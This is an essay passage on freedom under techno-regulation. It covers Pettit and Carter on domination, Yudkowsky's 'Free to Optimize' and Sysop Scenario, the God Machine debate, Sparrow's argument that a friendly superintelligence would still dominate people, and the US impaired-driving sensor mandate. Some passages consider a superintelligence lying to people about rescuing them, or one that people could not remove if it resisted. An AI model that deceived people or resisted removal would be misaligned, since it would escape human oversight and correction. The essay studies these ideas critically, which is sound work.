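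In a later reply, Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett suggest that people can ignore a possible interference if learning that it will never happen would change nothing important. In a traditional patriarchal society, employers might offer a woman a job if they heard that her husband was unusually tolerant, so his power matters. In San Francisco, where people expect husbands to be tolerant, the same news would change nothing. By a similar test, the mayor's power is already affecting people's lives if they would start driving to opposition meetings once they learned that he had no plans to stop them.

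Critics have answered with a counterexample. A terminally ill and deeply depressed woman has no desire to leave her house, and everybody knows it. Her husband could stop her if she tried. If people learned that he never would, their behaviour might not change, but he would still have the power to stop her.

The two sides mostly recommend similar policies in practice, because reducing an operator's uncontrolled power usually also reduces the chance that he will stop people from doing things. The two sides disagree about an operator who is extremely unlikely to misuse his power but answers to nobody. An AI might be such an operator.

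### People who never want what the block prevents

Most people living under a silent block are a little like the ill woman, because they don't want to do what it prevents. For example, a woman who never drinks might say she feels completely free to drive as she likes, even though her car has a secret alcohol sensor.

On the strict negative view, she has still lost two of her eight combinations. Carter gives the example of a man in Milan who cannot enter the Australian outback because the Australian government has fenced it off. He may never have planned to go there, but the fence still removes something he could have done.

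She may have lost some freedom even if she can still do everything she wants. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warns against defining freedom as being able to do what one wants, because people could then become freer just by wanting less. He compares this to a man with a wounded leg, who can escape the pain by healing the wound or by cutting off the leg. By that definition, a slave who had learned to want only what his master allowed would be perfectly free. According to *Notes to Positive and Negative Liberty* (Carter and Huseynli, 2026), Berlin found something like this ideal of freedom in St Ambrose, Epictetus and Kant, although he was thinking more of the wise person's independence than of getting rid of desires.

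The woman who never drinks did not know about the sensor and would have stayed sober anyway, so she has not given up any desires to suit it. Berlin's argument shows that her contentment is poor evidence of how free she is, because a contented slave could describe his life in the same way. It does not show that anyone is oppressing her.

It would be worse if the town changed her desires. Garnett imagines a secret brain chip that lets one person change what another prefers. With such chips, a town could make people lose interest in driving after a drink, without blocking any cars. Carter and Kramer both believe that brainwashing can reduce freedom, but Garnett argues that their theory cannot explain why the chip would do so, since preferring one thing does not prevent anybody from doing another. He thinks the chip makes people unfree because it subjects them to someone else's will.

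Some people would welcome the sensor. Carter accepts that a person can reasonably want fewer options to protect himself from his own weak will. A man who knows he makes bad decisions after midnight might pay to have the sensor fitted. He would lose two combinations but could still think the sensor worthwhile, because he also cares about things other than freedom.

Pettit has more trouble with people who welcome being controlled. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that his answer to Carter and Kramer leads to a dilemma, and that on one side of it he may have to accept that domination does not limit a person's freedom if she regards it as consistent with her own best interests. He would then be close to the view that Berlin attacked, because people could become free by approving of their masters.

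Pettit's own use of Berlin's idea points to the opposite conclusion. According to IEET's *Freedom*, he discusses Mary Wollstonecraft's description of wives who pleased their husbands so well that the husbands had no inclination to interfere. Pettit denies that this made the wives free, because people cannot free themselves by charming whoever has power over them, just as they cannot free themselves by giving up their desires.

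The woman who never drinks has done neither. She gets what she wants because her habits happen to match the operator's rules, but she did not choose those rules and cannot change them. With the sensor she has now, that is a very small loss compared with the lives the sensor might save.

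## If the regulator is a superintelligence

An alcohol sensor can do only one thing, so a woman who never drinks loses little to it. Some writers have imagined a regulator that can do almost anything, understands people better than they understand themselves, and sincerely wants to help them. Real regulators make mistakes and abuse their power, so people have reason to distrust them. If people would still have reason to object to a regulator without those faults, they must be objecting to the control itself.

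Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, considers a superintelligent regulator in *Free to Optimize*, starting from ordinary law. He used to think judges followed precedent out of respect for the past, which made no sense to him because later judges usually know more. Then he learned that courts also follow precedent to be predictable, so that people can sign a contract knowing how the law will treat it. He concluded that the purpose of law is to give people stable surroundings in which they can improve their own lives, rather than to make the world perfect.

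Human helpers always leave people much to do for themselves, because even devoted parents cannot predict or arrange a child's life in detail. A superintelligence that wanted to help might leave them less. Yudkowsky warns that it might arrange events so thoroughly that what happens to a person no longer depends on her choices. He also warns that people who believe help will always come may stop trying, as do some heirs with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund.

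### The AI that gives away $250

Yudkowsky illustrates the first danger with a gift of money. Suppose an AI predicts that a woman will make $999,750 if it leaves her alone. Its goal is for her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250. She then works just as she would have anyway and ends up with exactly $1,000,000. How much of this did she achieve through her own efforts?

Yudkowsky stages a debate about her achievement. A defender says that she made 99.975 per cent of the money herself. A sceptic replies that if she had done nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given her the whole million. On the sceptic's view, she only thought she was steering her future, because the AI had already settled that she would be a millionaire.

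The sceptic argues that even if the laws of physics settle everybody's future, they ordinarily settle the woman's future partly through her decisions, because she is part of the physical world. When an AI examines the possible outcomes before she does and picks one, her decisions play no part in settling her future.

The defender then argues that the AI gave the woman $250 and left, so if she had stopped working after that, she would have had only $250. The sceptic answers with Newcomb's Problem, in which a predictor who is almost never wrong offers a player an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The player can take both boxes or only the closed one, and the predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave the open one. Some philosophers say the player should take both, since the choice cannot change what is already inside. The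 sceptic would take only the closed box, because the people who do that become rich. By the same reasoning, if the woman had been going to stop working, the AI would have known and given her a million dollars instead of $250.

The defender then tries to show that this leads to an absurd conclusion by describing another AI, which gives the woman $1,000,000 whatever she does. She still earns her $999,750, so she has $1,999,750. This AI has given her four thousand times as much money as the first, yet the sceptic seems committed to saying that it has interfered with her life less. The sceptic accepts this, because every dollar she earns now makes her a dollar richer. But if an AI gave her the same million because it wanted her to have exactly $1,999,750, the sceptic would object again.

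| The AI's goal | Gift if she works | Her total if she works | Her total if she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $1,000,000 in total | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| A gift of $1,000,000 whatever she does | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |
| Exactly $1,999,750 in total | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 |

If she earns *e* herself, the AI that guarantees a minimum leaves her with the larger of *e* and $1,000,000, so her earnings make no difference until they pass $1,000,000. The AI with the fixed gift leaves her with *e* + $1,000,000, so everything she earns adds to her total.

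The defender finds this alarming. Two of the AIs in the table give the same woman the same million dollars, but the sceptic objects to only one of them, so a friendly AI would have to worry about how it reaches its decisions as well as what it does. Yudkowsky has the sceptic answer that this is sometimes reasonable. Somebody who wants a cure for cancer need not care who discovers it, but people care about how their lives go as well as where they end up. He says that people have a desire "not to be optimized too hard by an outside agent", where optimizing means steering events towards a preferred outcome.

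A commenter on the essay suggested putting the point more simply, by saying that the woman cares what the AI would have done if she had worked harder or less hard. This is an improvement because people could find out a good deal without inspecting the AI's reasoning, by comparing how it treats those who work with how it treats those who don't.

Another commenter objected that the woman's future still depends heavily on her choices, even with the $250 AI. If she works, she becomes rich through her own career, and if she doesn't, she lives idly on a gift. He is right that these are very different lives. The AI has taken over only how much money she has, because that is the only outcome it has a goal about.

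Prevention works in the same way. An alcohol sensor guarantees a minimum, because the pedestrian survives even if the woman decides to drive drunk, but it lets her decide the rest of her evening. An AI whose goal was for everyone to be home, safe and contented by midnight would leave her much less to decide, even if it never blocked anything and used only well-timed phone calls and lucky coincidences. Carter's method of counting the actions open to her could miss this loss, because she could still perform every one of them.

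### Wanting to steer and believing that one steers

The other danger was that people stop trying when they expect help. Yudkowsky considers whether the AI could avoid this by falsely announcing that it would not rescue anyone, then rescuing them when things went badly. He remarks that this did not work very well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the American central bank, but that a superintelligence might be more convincing.

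He rejects the lie even if it would work, because people can have preferences about how the world really is, such as "I want to really steer my own life, not just believe that I do". He compares this with wanting a love affair with another conscious being. A man who unknowingly falls in love with a puppet may feel just as happy, but he has not got what he wanted.

The philosopher Toby Ord asked in the comments whether two people with identical brain states could be having different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky answered that they could, because by "fun" he meant what makes a life good, not a feeling. Ord replied that this was a strange use of the word. Their disagreement about the word doesn't matter here, because Ord could use "fun" for the feeling and still accept that the man with the puppet is missing something.

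With silent prevention, a driver who never learns about her sensor feels the same as she would without it. That is enough if she only wants to feel in charge of her life, but if she wants to be in charge of it, the silent block may take away something she cares about while she still believes she has it.

The argument applies only to people who have this preference, and only to the parts of life it covers. Yudkowsky gives no evidence of how many people have it. Someone might care a lot about really choosing her own work and friends, but not at all about really being able to run over a pedestrian. She might even be glad to have the sensor without knowing about it. She would object to a secret sensor mainly because nobody had asked her, and because the people who installed it could secretly block other things.

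Keeping the sensor secret has one advantage on Yudkowsky's account, because drivers who don't know about it have no reason to become careless. But secrecy keeps them careful only by deceiving them about how much depends on their care.

### A world with better rules

Yudkowsky proposes that the AI help everybody in the same way and then stop. He thinks people will pray to anything resembling a god. If an AI adapted the world to each person's needs, people would have good reason to plead with it instead of solving their own problems. But people know that gravity does not respond to individual needs, so instead of asking it for exceptions, they have studied it and learned to build aeroplanes.

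He therefore imagines an AI that gives people a world with improved rules and does not meddle beyond that. The rules would be stable, and simple enough for people to understand and use for their own purposes. He offers this as a minimum that any other proposal ought to match. He does not claim it is the best possible kind of help, but says he has not yet thought of one less "poisonous" to human beings.

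As one commenter pointed out, Hayek had already made much the same argument about law. Another commenter said he would rather live under a fixed rule that pays unemployed people a certain amount for a certain number of weeks than have an official decide how much money would be good for him. The official might sometimes make the better decision, because she could see that one man needed more help and that another would waste it, but under a fixed rule nobody has a reason to try to impress her.

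Yudkowsky adds that modern legal systems do badly by his standard, because nobody can know all the regulations. A commenter suggested keeping the whole law short enough for one person to read in a month while sleeping eight hours a night.

The essay does not say what the improved rules would be. A commenter proposed fixing the worst problems, such as accidental death, illness and asteroids, and otherwise leaving people alone. This is easy to picture for some of these harms. If a certain virus could no longer infect human cells, people would be safer without anyone having to know what they were doing or why. Harm that people do to each other is more difficult to prevent this way.

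### Rules that need a mind to run them

One commenter objected that the rules people would want added to the world refer to complicated things with no simple physical description, whereas the law of gravity refers to simple physical quantities such as mass and distance. He thought such rules might be so complex that running them would in effect require intelligence.

Violence is an example of what he had in mind. A surgeon and a murderer may make the same cut with the same kind of knife. Boxers agree to hit each other, and a violent push can save someone from a bus. A new law of physics that kept blades from entering human flesh would prevent both stabbings and surgery. To prevent only the stabbings, something would have to work out what the person holding the knife intended and whether the other person had consented.

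The commenter worried that people would then live under an alien mind disguised as a law of nature. He thought it might be better for such a mind to seem like a person, because people are good at predicting one another.

One reply was that people can find a rule simple even if applying it takes a lot of thought. A judge's reasoning is far more complicated than the equations of electromagnetism, but most people find judges easier to predict because they can reason in a similar way themselves. Another reply was that only the rules have to be comprehensible, not the process that produces them, and an AI that understood people well could make sure they could follow the rules.

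These replies deal with the worry about understanding, since "nobody can stab anyone" is an easy rule to learn and plan around. But a mind still has to apply the rule, and it must observe people to do so. For most harm between people, then, Yudkowsky's laws of nature do become something very close to watch and stop. If the mind blunts the knife before it touches anyone, that is a conditional block, and if it seizes the attacker's arm halfway, that is watch and stop, but both require much the same watching.

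Part of the proposal still holds. A mind that applies one published rule to everyone is different from a mind that decides how each person's life should turn out. People could plan around a published rule. Pleading with the AI would gain them nothing in clear cases but would help in unclear ones, so it would be more like an honest court present everywhere than like gravity. For example, if a man had agreed to a dangerous stunt while drunk, somebody would have to decide whether his consent counted, and both he and the stuntman would want to argue about it.

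A superintelligence could use cruder rules that don't require it to watch people, like the town's rule allowing only cars without steering wheels. But such rules would also prevent many harmless acts, and people who could no longer do them might reasonably prefer to be watched.

### An operating system for the Solar System

Yudkowsky had earlier imagined an AI that openly acts as such a mind. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which discusses how to build AI that benefits people, describes one possible future called the *Sysop Scenario*, named after the operator of a computer system. In it, a superintelligent AI becomes the operating system for all the matter in the Solar System, and nobody can do anything with that matter without the AI's permission. He calls it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself".

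The Sysop grants any request that does not break its rules, even a request to become superintelligent. Nobody can use it to kill another person, take more than their share of the Solar System's resources, or upgrade someone against their will.

Yudkowsky argues for the Sysop by criticising Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1998). Most humans in the novel live as computer programs in independent communities called polises, all of which are peaceful. Yudkowsky doubts that freedom, wealth and immortality would be enough to keep the peace. If weapons are stronger than defences, a single aggressor could destroy every community that isn't already protected. He thinks one would eventually appear, just as the ace of spades must come up if you keep turning over playing cards. If defences are stronger, he thinks the result could be even worse, because the rulers of one polis could create trillions of conscious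 beings and torture them, and nobody outside could break in.

A single system underneath all the communities, the Sysop, would solve both problems. Each community could still have its own rules, but the Sysop would step in if anyone tried to create and abuse another conscious being. It would also be present on Earth among people who wanted nothing to do with advanced technology. Yudkowsky hopes it would be "utterly unobtrusive" there, but it would still stop anyone from creating an AI on a home computer to torment.

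To do that, the Sysop would have to know what every home computer was running, so it would be watching everyone all the time, including people who never noticed.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky suggests that the Sysop could make itself invisible to anyone who dislikes the appearance of interference. That person could do whatever he wanted with any matter he controlled, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at somebody's house, he would get an "illegal operation" error, like the message from a crashed computer program. Yudkowsky admits this sounds like a child's fantasy, but he wants to show that "omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness".

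The man learns from the error message that he has been blocked, unlike the driver of a car that won't start and gives no reason. Keeping the Sysop invisible the rest of the time only reduces his frustration, since it can still see and stop as much as before. In the later essay *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky asks for more than reduced frustration, because people may care whether they are really steering their lives. The essay also casts doubt on having an all-powerful Sysop grant any permissible request, since such a being is very like the god that he expects people to waste their lives praying to.

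To people who think nobody should have so much power, Yudkowsky replies that humans evolved to abuse power, so it is reasonable to fear it in human hands, but a mind without that evolutionary history need not have the same tendency. He also says that a friendly AI, rather than its programmers, should decide whether there will be a Sysop, after working out the consequences. If the AI found that no single entity can be trusted with power, or that the suffering of people who hate Sysops would outweigh the value of the Sysop's protection, it should choose independent civilisations instead. He treats these as factual questions, but better predictions would not settle the matter for someone who believes it is wrong to live at another's mercy.

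### The God Machine

The Sysop controls matter but leaves people's minds alone. In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012), the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined a computer that acts on the mind directly. The paper defends using drugs and other biological methods to make people morally better. Their God Machine monitors what people think and intend, predicts what they will decide, and intervenes only to prevent a decision to do something morally atrocious.

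Suppose a man is about to decide to murder his brother. Under the Sysop, he would make the decision, reach for a weapon and find that it didn't work. The God Machine would stop him from making the decision at all. If nobody had told him about the machine, he might believe that he had thought better of it.

The machine resembles Black in Frankfurt's example, who watches another man's mind and steps in only if he has to. It is a form of watch and stop, with the most intrusive watching imaginable. It would rarely intervene, because most people never come close to deciding on murder. But it would stop a would-be murderer from even making the decision, whereas a woman with a secret alcohol sensor in her car can still decide to drive drunk.

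In *Better Living Through Chemistry* (2013), Robert Sparrow reports that Savulescu and Persson concede that biological interventions reduce people's freedom when they make people act against their inclinations. But they say that the God Machine does not infringe the freedom of people who choose to act morally, because it never has to interfere with them.

They also argue that the people the machine does stop lose little, because it only makes impossible what they were already not free to do. A literature review, *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, quotes them as saying that nobody is free to commit serious crimes even now, because the law forbids it.

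This argument uses the word "free" in two senses. People are not permitted to commit murder, but they are free to commit it in the sense that they can until somebody stops them, and the machine takes away this second freedom. If law and prevention were equivalent, there would be no reason to build the machine.

Savulescu and Persson's better argument is that having no victims of serious crime outweighs any loss of freedom. The review quotes another philosopher, David DeGrazia, who agrees that "we should not exaggerate the value of freedom", since moral behaviour also matters, no matter how free it is.

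### The freedom to fall

John Harris, a British philosopher who supports many other kinds of human enhancement, is the best-known critic of this project. He wants to protect what he calls the freedom to fall, a phrase he takes from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". In Harris's view, being good means choosing for a reason not to do wrong, so merely happening to do no evil is not enough.

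This explains why Harris argues in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) that the only reliable methods of moral improvement are education, upbringing and general improvements in people's ability to think. These all help people work out what they ought to do, but the God Machine does not help the would-be murderer do this.

*Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016), a reply to Harris, argues that effective moral enhancement depends on moral reasoning and does not replace it. Persson and Savulescu also say that the God Machine would leave people with extensive freedom, and that preventing harm to victims justifies the machine's limits on that freedom. They do not count the machine as a moral enhancement, because it blocks decisions without improving anyone's motives.

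In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) responds that their original proposal did not distinguish between ensuring that people behave better and making them want to. He asks whether anything could properly be called a moral enhancement if it denied people the chance to choose for themselves to try to be good. The two sides agree more than this exchange suggests. If the machine does not make people better, its supporters have to defend it as crime prevention, and Harris's question about what counts as enhancement no longer applies, although his claim that people should be free to fall still does.

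Later critics have asked what that freedom consists of. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* distinguishes the freedom to do wrong from the freedom to choose to do wrong. Someone who has lost only the first may keep all his bad motives but be unable to act on them. An alcohol sensor and the Sysop both restrict people in this way. The God Machine takes away the freedom to choose, which Harris has more reason to value if he thinks goodness lies in choosing.

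The same article finds Harris inconsistent about why the freedom to fall matters. He says both that autonomy requires it and that people cannot be virtuous without it. These reasons are compatible, but they lead to different conclusions about the God Machine. The machine does limited damage if the freedom matters for virtue, because people still have every lesser temptation to resist. If it matters for autonomy, the machine's supporters can appeal to Raz's view that evil options add nothing to the value of autonomy.

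Another objection is that the machine would make it hard to know who deserves credit. Imagine a man who thinks about poisoning his rich uncle and then drops the idea. If the machine works silently, neither he nor his wife can tell whether his conscience or the machine stopped him. A fairly simple solution is for the machine to tell people whenever it intervenes. Anyone who never got such a message could then be confident that their decisions were their own. This works only if the machine is honest, and some people would learn unwelcome things about themselves.

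### A friendly master

Sparrow thinks both sides focus too much on which options a person has. He argues that freedom is also a relation between people. A teacher who tries to make a child kinder must be ready to give reasons, and the child may one day answer with better ones. Someone who alters another person's brain does not have to persuade that person of anything. Even if both methods produced the same change in the brain, Sparrow would say that only the teacher had respected the person's freedom.

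Sparrow then applies Pettit's example of the kindly slave-owner to the God Machine. The machine intervenes only when someone intends a grave wrong, but the same techniques could change anybody's mind about anything. It therefore dominates everyone, including people whose minds it never changes. Savulescu and Persson had said that people who choose to act morally keep their freedom. Sparrow replies that by removing the freedom to fall, the machine removes people's freedom "altogether".

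That last claim is too strong if freedom comes in degrees. It implies that a machine that stops a handful of murders would remove freedom as completely as one that chooses everyone's career, yet hardly anybody would be indifferent between them. Sparrow could reply that being free is a status, like not being a slave, and that slaves with gentle masters are better off than other slaves but no freer. This is consistent, but it means that people could have good reasons unrelated to freedom in his sense for preferring one machine to the other.

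Sparrow also has a practical objection. Savulescu and Persson believe that human beings are not moral enough to be trusted with their existing technology. If so, he sees no reason to trust them with a technology for controlling motives, which a dictator could use to make people docile. To use it safely, a society would need strong democratic institutions and well-informed citizens, and a society with those might not need the technology. Sparrow does not object to people using drugs to control themselves. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, and Sparrow points out that Ulysses could have achieved the same result by drinking too much wine to stand up.

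Ten years later, Sparrow extended the argument to superintelligence in general. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) begins with a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that, if people were lucky, intelligent machines might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow argues that a superintelligence would dominate people even if it were friendly, as many researchers who worry about superintelligence hope to make it. In his view, freedom requires a kind of equality that pets do not have with their owners, however kind the owners are.

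If Sparrow is right, Yudkowsky's explanation of why an AI need not abuse its power does not answer the objection to the Sysop, because the objection does not depend on abuse. Having the AI work silently would not help either, because people would still have a master, even if they found it easier to forget.

Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that being dominated by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad. Many people are already dominated by violent husbands, criminal gangs or unaccountable police, and an AI that protected them could replace several masters with one. But people can sometimes leave a husband or overthrow a government, and they could probably never remove a superintelligence that resisted.

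The AI could avoid being a master if it changed the rules of the world and then gave up the power to change them again. Yudkowsky's improved rules come close to this, since the AI does not meddle once they are in place. The AI could perhaps abolish a disease and leave, but abolishing murder would require some mind to stay behind to tell murderers from surgeons, and somebody would need the power to correct that mind's mistakes. If people held that power, some of them could use it to dominate the rest. If the AI held it, everyone would depend on its kindness, which is Sparrow's objection.

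## Whether harm can be blocked without watching

Part of the appeal of techno-regulation is that it seems to make surveillance unnecessary, since nobody has to look for offenders when offending is impossible. Whether it does depends on what a device has to find out before it blocks someone. A superintelligence that prevented stabbings would have to watch people closely enough to tell murderers from surgeons, and much simpler devices have a version of the same problem.

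Rich points out that a law requiring bars and automatic bolts on every house would gather no information, because bars don't distinguish criminal conduct from legal conduct. They also stop a woman who has lost her keys from climbing in through her own kitchen window. A design that spares innocent people has to measure something. A car capped at 130 kilometres an hour needs to measure only its own speed, but one held to the limit on each road must also detect which road it is on.

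| Design | What it has to sense | Where the judgement happens | What somebody could store or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars on every window | Nothing | In the rule, before anyone acts | Nothing |
| One top speed for all roads | The car's speed | In the car | Speeds |
| A speed cap that follows local limits | Speed and location | In the car, with a map | Journeys |
| Alcohol sensor | Alcohol in the breath or skin | In the car | Readings and times |
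| Camera that looks for impairment | Eyes, face and steering | In the car | Images, readings and times |
| Screening of requests to an AI service | The words of each request | Usually on the company's computers | Whole conversations |

People don't always count sensing as surveillance. Nobody minds a thermostat measuring a room all day, because nobody learns anything about the people in it. A block can reduce what officials observe while increasing what machines measure. Rich argues that a sensor in every car would make police sobriety checkpoints unnecessary. According to expert testimony he cites, checkpoints generally lead to the arrest of about one in every hundred drivers stopped, and the other 99 still have to satisfy a police officer. The sensors would test far more people than any checkpoint, but no officer would have to look at them. Whether drivers would have more privacy would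 depend mostly on what happened to the readings.

### The American mandate

The United States has passed a law requiring this kind of technology in new cars, though it has not taken effect. In 2008, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets American car-safety standards, and a carmakers' group started developing the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS). Rich had this device in mind when he wrote about impossibility structures. One version analyses the driver's breath, and the other shines infrared light on the driver's skin.

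The developers want both versions to be passive, working without the driver doing anything. The alcohol locks that courts order for convicted drunk drivers instead require the driver to blow into a tube. Rich thinks a passive sensor intrudes less on autonomy, since forcing people to do something is generally worse than stopping them from doing something. But a driver who blows into a tube every morning knows that her car is testing her. Because a passive sensor requires nothing of her, she could easily forget about it, and it would be easy to keep secret from her.

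In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to write a rule within three years. The law, which NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) quotes, allows two kinds of system or a combination of them. One detects whether the driver's blood alcohol has reached the legal limit, which is 0.08 grams per decilitre in most of the country. The other monitors the driver's performance to identify whether she may be impaired. Either kind must be able to prevent or limit the car's operation.

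The law therefore covers two of the arrangements in the drunk-driving example. A sensor that keeps the car from starting is a conditional block. A system that judges how someone steers has to let her drive first, so it is a form of watch and stop. Because the car is already moving by then, it is harder to know what it should do next. NHTSA thinks that keeping a parked car from moving would probably work well, but warns that stopping a car in a traffic lane could itself have serious consequences.

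Cameras also capture much more than an alcohol sensor does. They can track a driver's glances and facial features, and most existing systems are designed to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), an earlier request for public comment, listed distinguishing between types of impairment as an unsolved problem. Whether a driver is drunk or exhausted may not matter to other people on the road, but it matters a great deal to the driver if the car records that she was drunk.

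The cheapest way to comply with the law, using a camera, is also the one that observes drivers most closely. The *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) from Mothers Against Drunk Driving, a campaign group that helped draft the law, estimates that the breath sensor would initially cost $150 to $200 per car. Adding impairment detection to a car that already has a driver-monitoring camera could cost less than $10, because the manufacturer would only have to send a software update. The manufacturer could probably also change the function remotely later.

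NHTSA missed its deadline. In February 2026, it told Congress that no car in production could passively measure whether a driver had reached the legal alcohol limit, and that detection near the limit still had an unacceptably high error rate. It also had to address privacy, cybersecurity and public acceptance before it could propose a rule, and it gave no date for a proposal. It had not formally proposed a rule by late October 2026, according to The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026). The delay matters because 12,429 people died in 2023 in crashes involving a driver at or over the limit.

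### What the readings would reveal

Even a perfectly accurate sensor would reveal things about people who obey the law. Rich imagines a driver whose car regularly detects a small, legal amount of alcohol when she starts it at lunchtime. A record of this could suggest that she is an alcoholic, has a busy social life or doesn't care much about her job. Her insurer might consider her a greater risk, and advertisers might try to sell her headache pills and breath fresheners. Rich expects this problem wherever a block has to separate crimes from similar legal acts. For example, a filter against child pornography would also detect visits to legal pornographic sites.

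He also worries about what companies might add to the device. A car that already has a sensor and a computer could easily hold a location tracker, and businesses and government agencies would find the information useful. He calls this *piggybacking* and expects strong pressure for it. He doubts that removing drivers' names would solve the problem, because researchers have often identified people from supposedly anonymous data.

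Rich agrees that storing nothing would protect privacy best, but it would make mistakes harder to correct. American courts treat a driving licence as property, so the government has to follow a fair procedure before it interferes with someone's use of it. A hearing before each block would make the sensor useless. Rich thinks a hearing afterwards may be enough, but a driver who says a faulty sensor made her miss a day's work will need evidence. He therefore recommends that the device keep a record of its operation.

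Testing the sensors instead of keeping records about drivers could avoid much of this conflict. NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates the breath of a drunk person, and Rich suggests testing sensors during a car's annual inspection. A mechanic could use such a device to check whether a sensor worked without finding out whether the car's owner drinks. The inspection would not settle a complaint about what the sensor did on a particular morning. To help settle such complaints, the car could keep its readings for a week and then erase them unless the driver asked to save them, although the police might try to obtain them in the meantime.

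### The fight in Congress

Much of the public argument is about whether the law puts a "kill switch" in every car. The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* reports that Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, said the law would let the government control people's cars. Chris Swonger, who heads a distillers' trade association, replied that there would be no switch, government control or data sharing. Even The Blaze, which criticizes the mandate, says the law does not give the police or the government a button to shut down cars remotely.

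The promises about data are less dependable. Reason's *All New Cars Could Have Mandatory Surveillance Tech* (2026) quotes Robert Strassburger, head of the carmakers' group working on DADSS, as saying in 2022 that the data would "never leave the vehicle". MADD also opposes any system that collects, stores or sells drivers' data, but neither of them will write the rule. Jalopnik's *Congress Votes Not To Repeal Mandatory Kill Switch* complains that the law doesn't adequately address who will own the data, where it will be stored and who will see it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Driver Impairment and Privacy* urges regulators to limit what cars collect and keep, and notes that the law requires accuracy without specifying how much.

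Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, objects that the dashboard would become the driver's "judge", "jury" and "executioner". This objection would remain even if no data left the car. In his example, a mother swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet, and her car classifies her as impaired and turns off, leaving her no way to appeal. Keeping the decision inside the car protects her privacy but makes this problem worse, because nobody else can see what happened and overrule the decision.

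His ally Scott Perry argues that once cars can shut themselves down, letting the government do it remotely is a small technological step. This is a fair warning about what a later law might require, especially if the system depends on software updates, but the law Congress passed in 2021 does not require remote shutdown.

In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against Massie's attempt to remove the mandate's funding, with 57 Republicans opposing him. A separate bill to repeal the mandate was still waiting for a committee vote in February. In April, Chip Roy of Texas proposed repealing the mandate through an amendment to a law on foreign surveillance. Massie would prefer to put alcohol locks in the cars of convicted drunk drivers. That would restrict testing to people who have already broken the law, but it could not prevent first offences.

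### How many blocks would be wrong

Even if a sensor catches 99 per cent of impaired drivers and wrongly blocks only 0.1 per cent of sober ones, the share of its blocks that are mistaken depends on how common impaired driving is. The table shows what would happen over a million trips.

| Trips with an impaired driver | Impaired drivers blocked | Sober drivers blocked | Share of blocks that are wrong |
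|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent (10,000) | 9,900 | 990 | 9 per cent |
| 0.056 per cent (about 560) | About 554 | About 1,000 | 64 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent (100) | 99 | About 1,000 | 91 per cent |

If *p* is the proportion of trips with an impaired driver, *s* the proportion of impaired drivers the sensor catches and *f* the proportion of sober drivers it wrongly blocks, the share of blocks that are wrong is

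*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*].

The sensor is equally accurate in all three rows. It wrongly blocks about a thousand sober drivers in each, because nearly everyone is sober, but there are fewer drunk drivers to catch in each successive row.

The middle row is a rough estimate for the United States that combines figures from different sources and years. NHTSA cites 227 billion driving trips a year and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or around one impaired trip in 1,800. The proportion is much higher on weekend nights. Rich cites a 2007 survey in which 2.2 per cent of drivers on those nights were over the limit. At that rate, only about 4 per cent of the same sensor's blocks would be wrong.

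NHTSA says that even a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes a year, including drunk drivers it failed to stop. That estimate seems too low, because a mistake on one in every thousand trips would add up to 227 million mistakes over 227 billion trips. NHTSA does not explain the difference, but it may be assuming that mistakes happen mainly with drivers near the legal limit, and few drivers are.

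A trade association for carmakers has warned that if one trip in 10,000 produced a false alarm, thousands of sober drivers could be unable to drive each day. If every car had a sensor, NHTSA's number of trips would imply about 62,000 false alarms a day. But if the sensor also caught 99 per cent of impaired drivers, only about 15 per cent of the trips it blocked would have a sober driver.

If the sensor in the table had prevented 99 per cent of the deaths in 2023, it would have wrongly blocked about 18,000 sober trips for every life it saved. With one false alarm in 10,000, it would have blocked about 1,800. Many people would accept 1,800 delayed journeys to save a life, particularly if most delays lasted only a few minutes, but they might feel differently if some of the drivers were on their way to hospital.

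A second test could shorten many of the delays. If the two results were independent, a sober driver would have a one in a million chance of failing both (0.1 per cent of 0.1 per cent), and the sensor would still catch about 98 per cent of impaired drivers. But the results may not be independent, because a camera that mistakes a woman's drooping eyelid for a sign of drunkenness will probably make the same mistake a minute later.

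Designers can also block drivers slightly below the legal limit, as Rich recommends, so that the sensor misses fewer drunk drivers. This reverses the old legal principle that it is better to let ten guilty people go free than to convict an innocent one. Rich thinks the reversal is justified because a block does far less harm than a conviction, and because people just under the limit drive somewhat less safely anyway. But blocking them would enforce a stricter rule than the one legislators passed.

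A sensor set to a higher limit, such as a blood alcohol level of 0.15, would hardly ever stop a sober driver, yet it could still prevent many deaths. Rich reports that drivers over the legal limit were involved in nearly 10,000 deaths in 2010, and more than 6,000 of those deaths involved a driver above 0.15. NHTSA can't choose a higher limit for sensors that measure alcohol, because Congress tied them to the legal limit.

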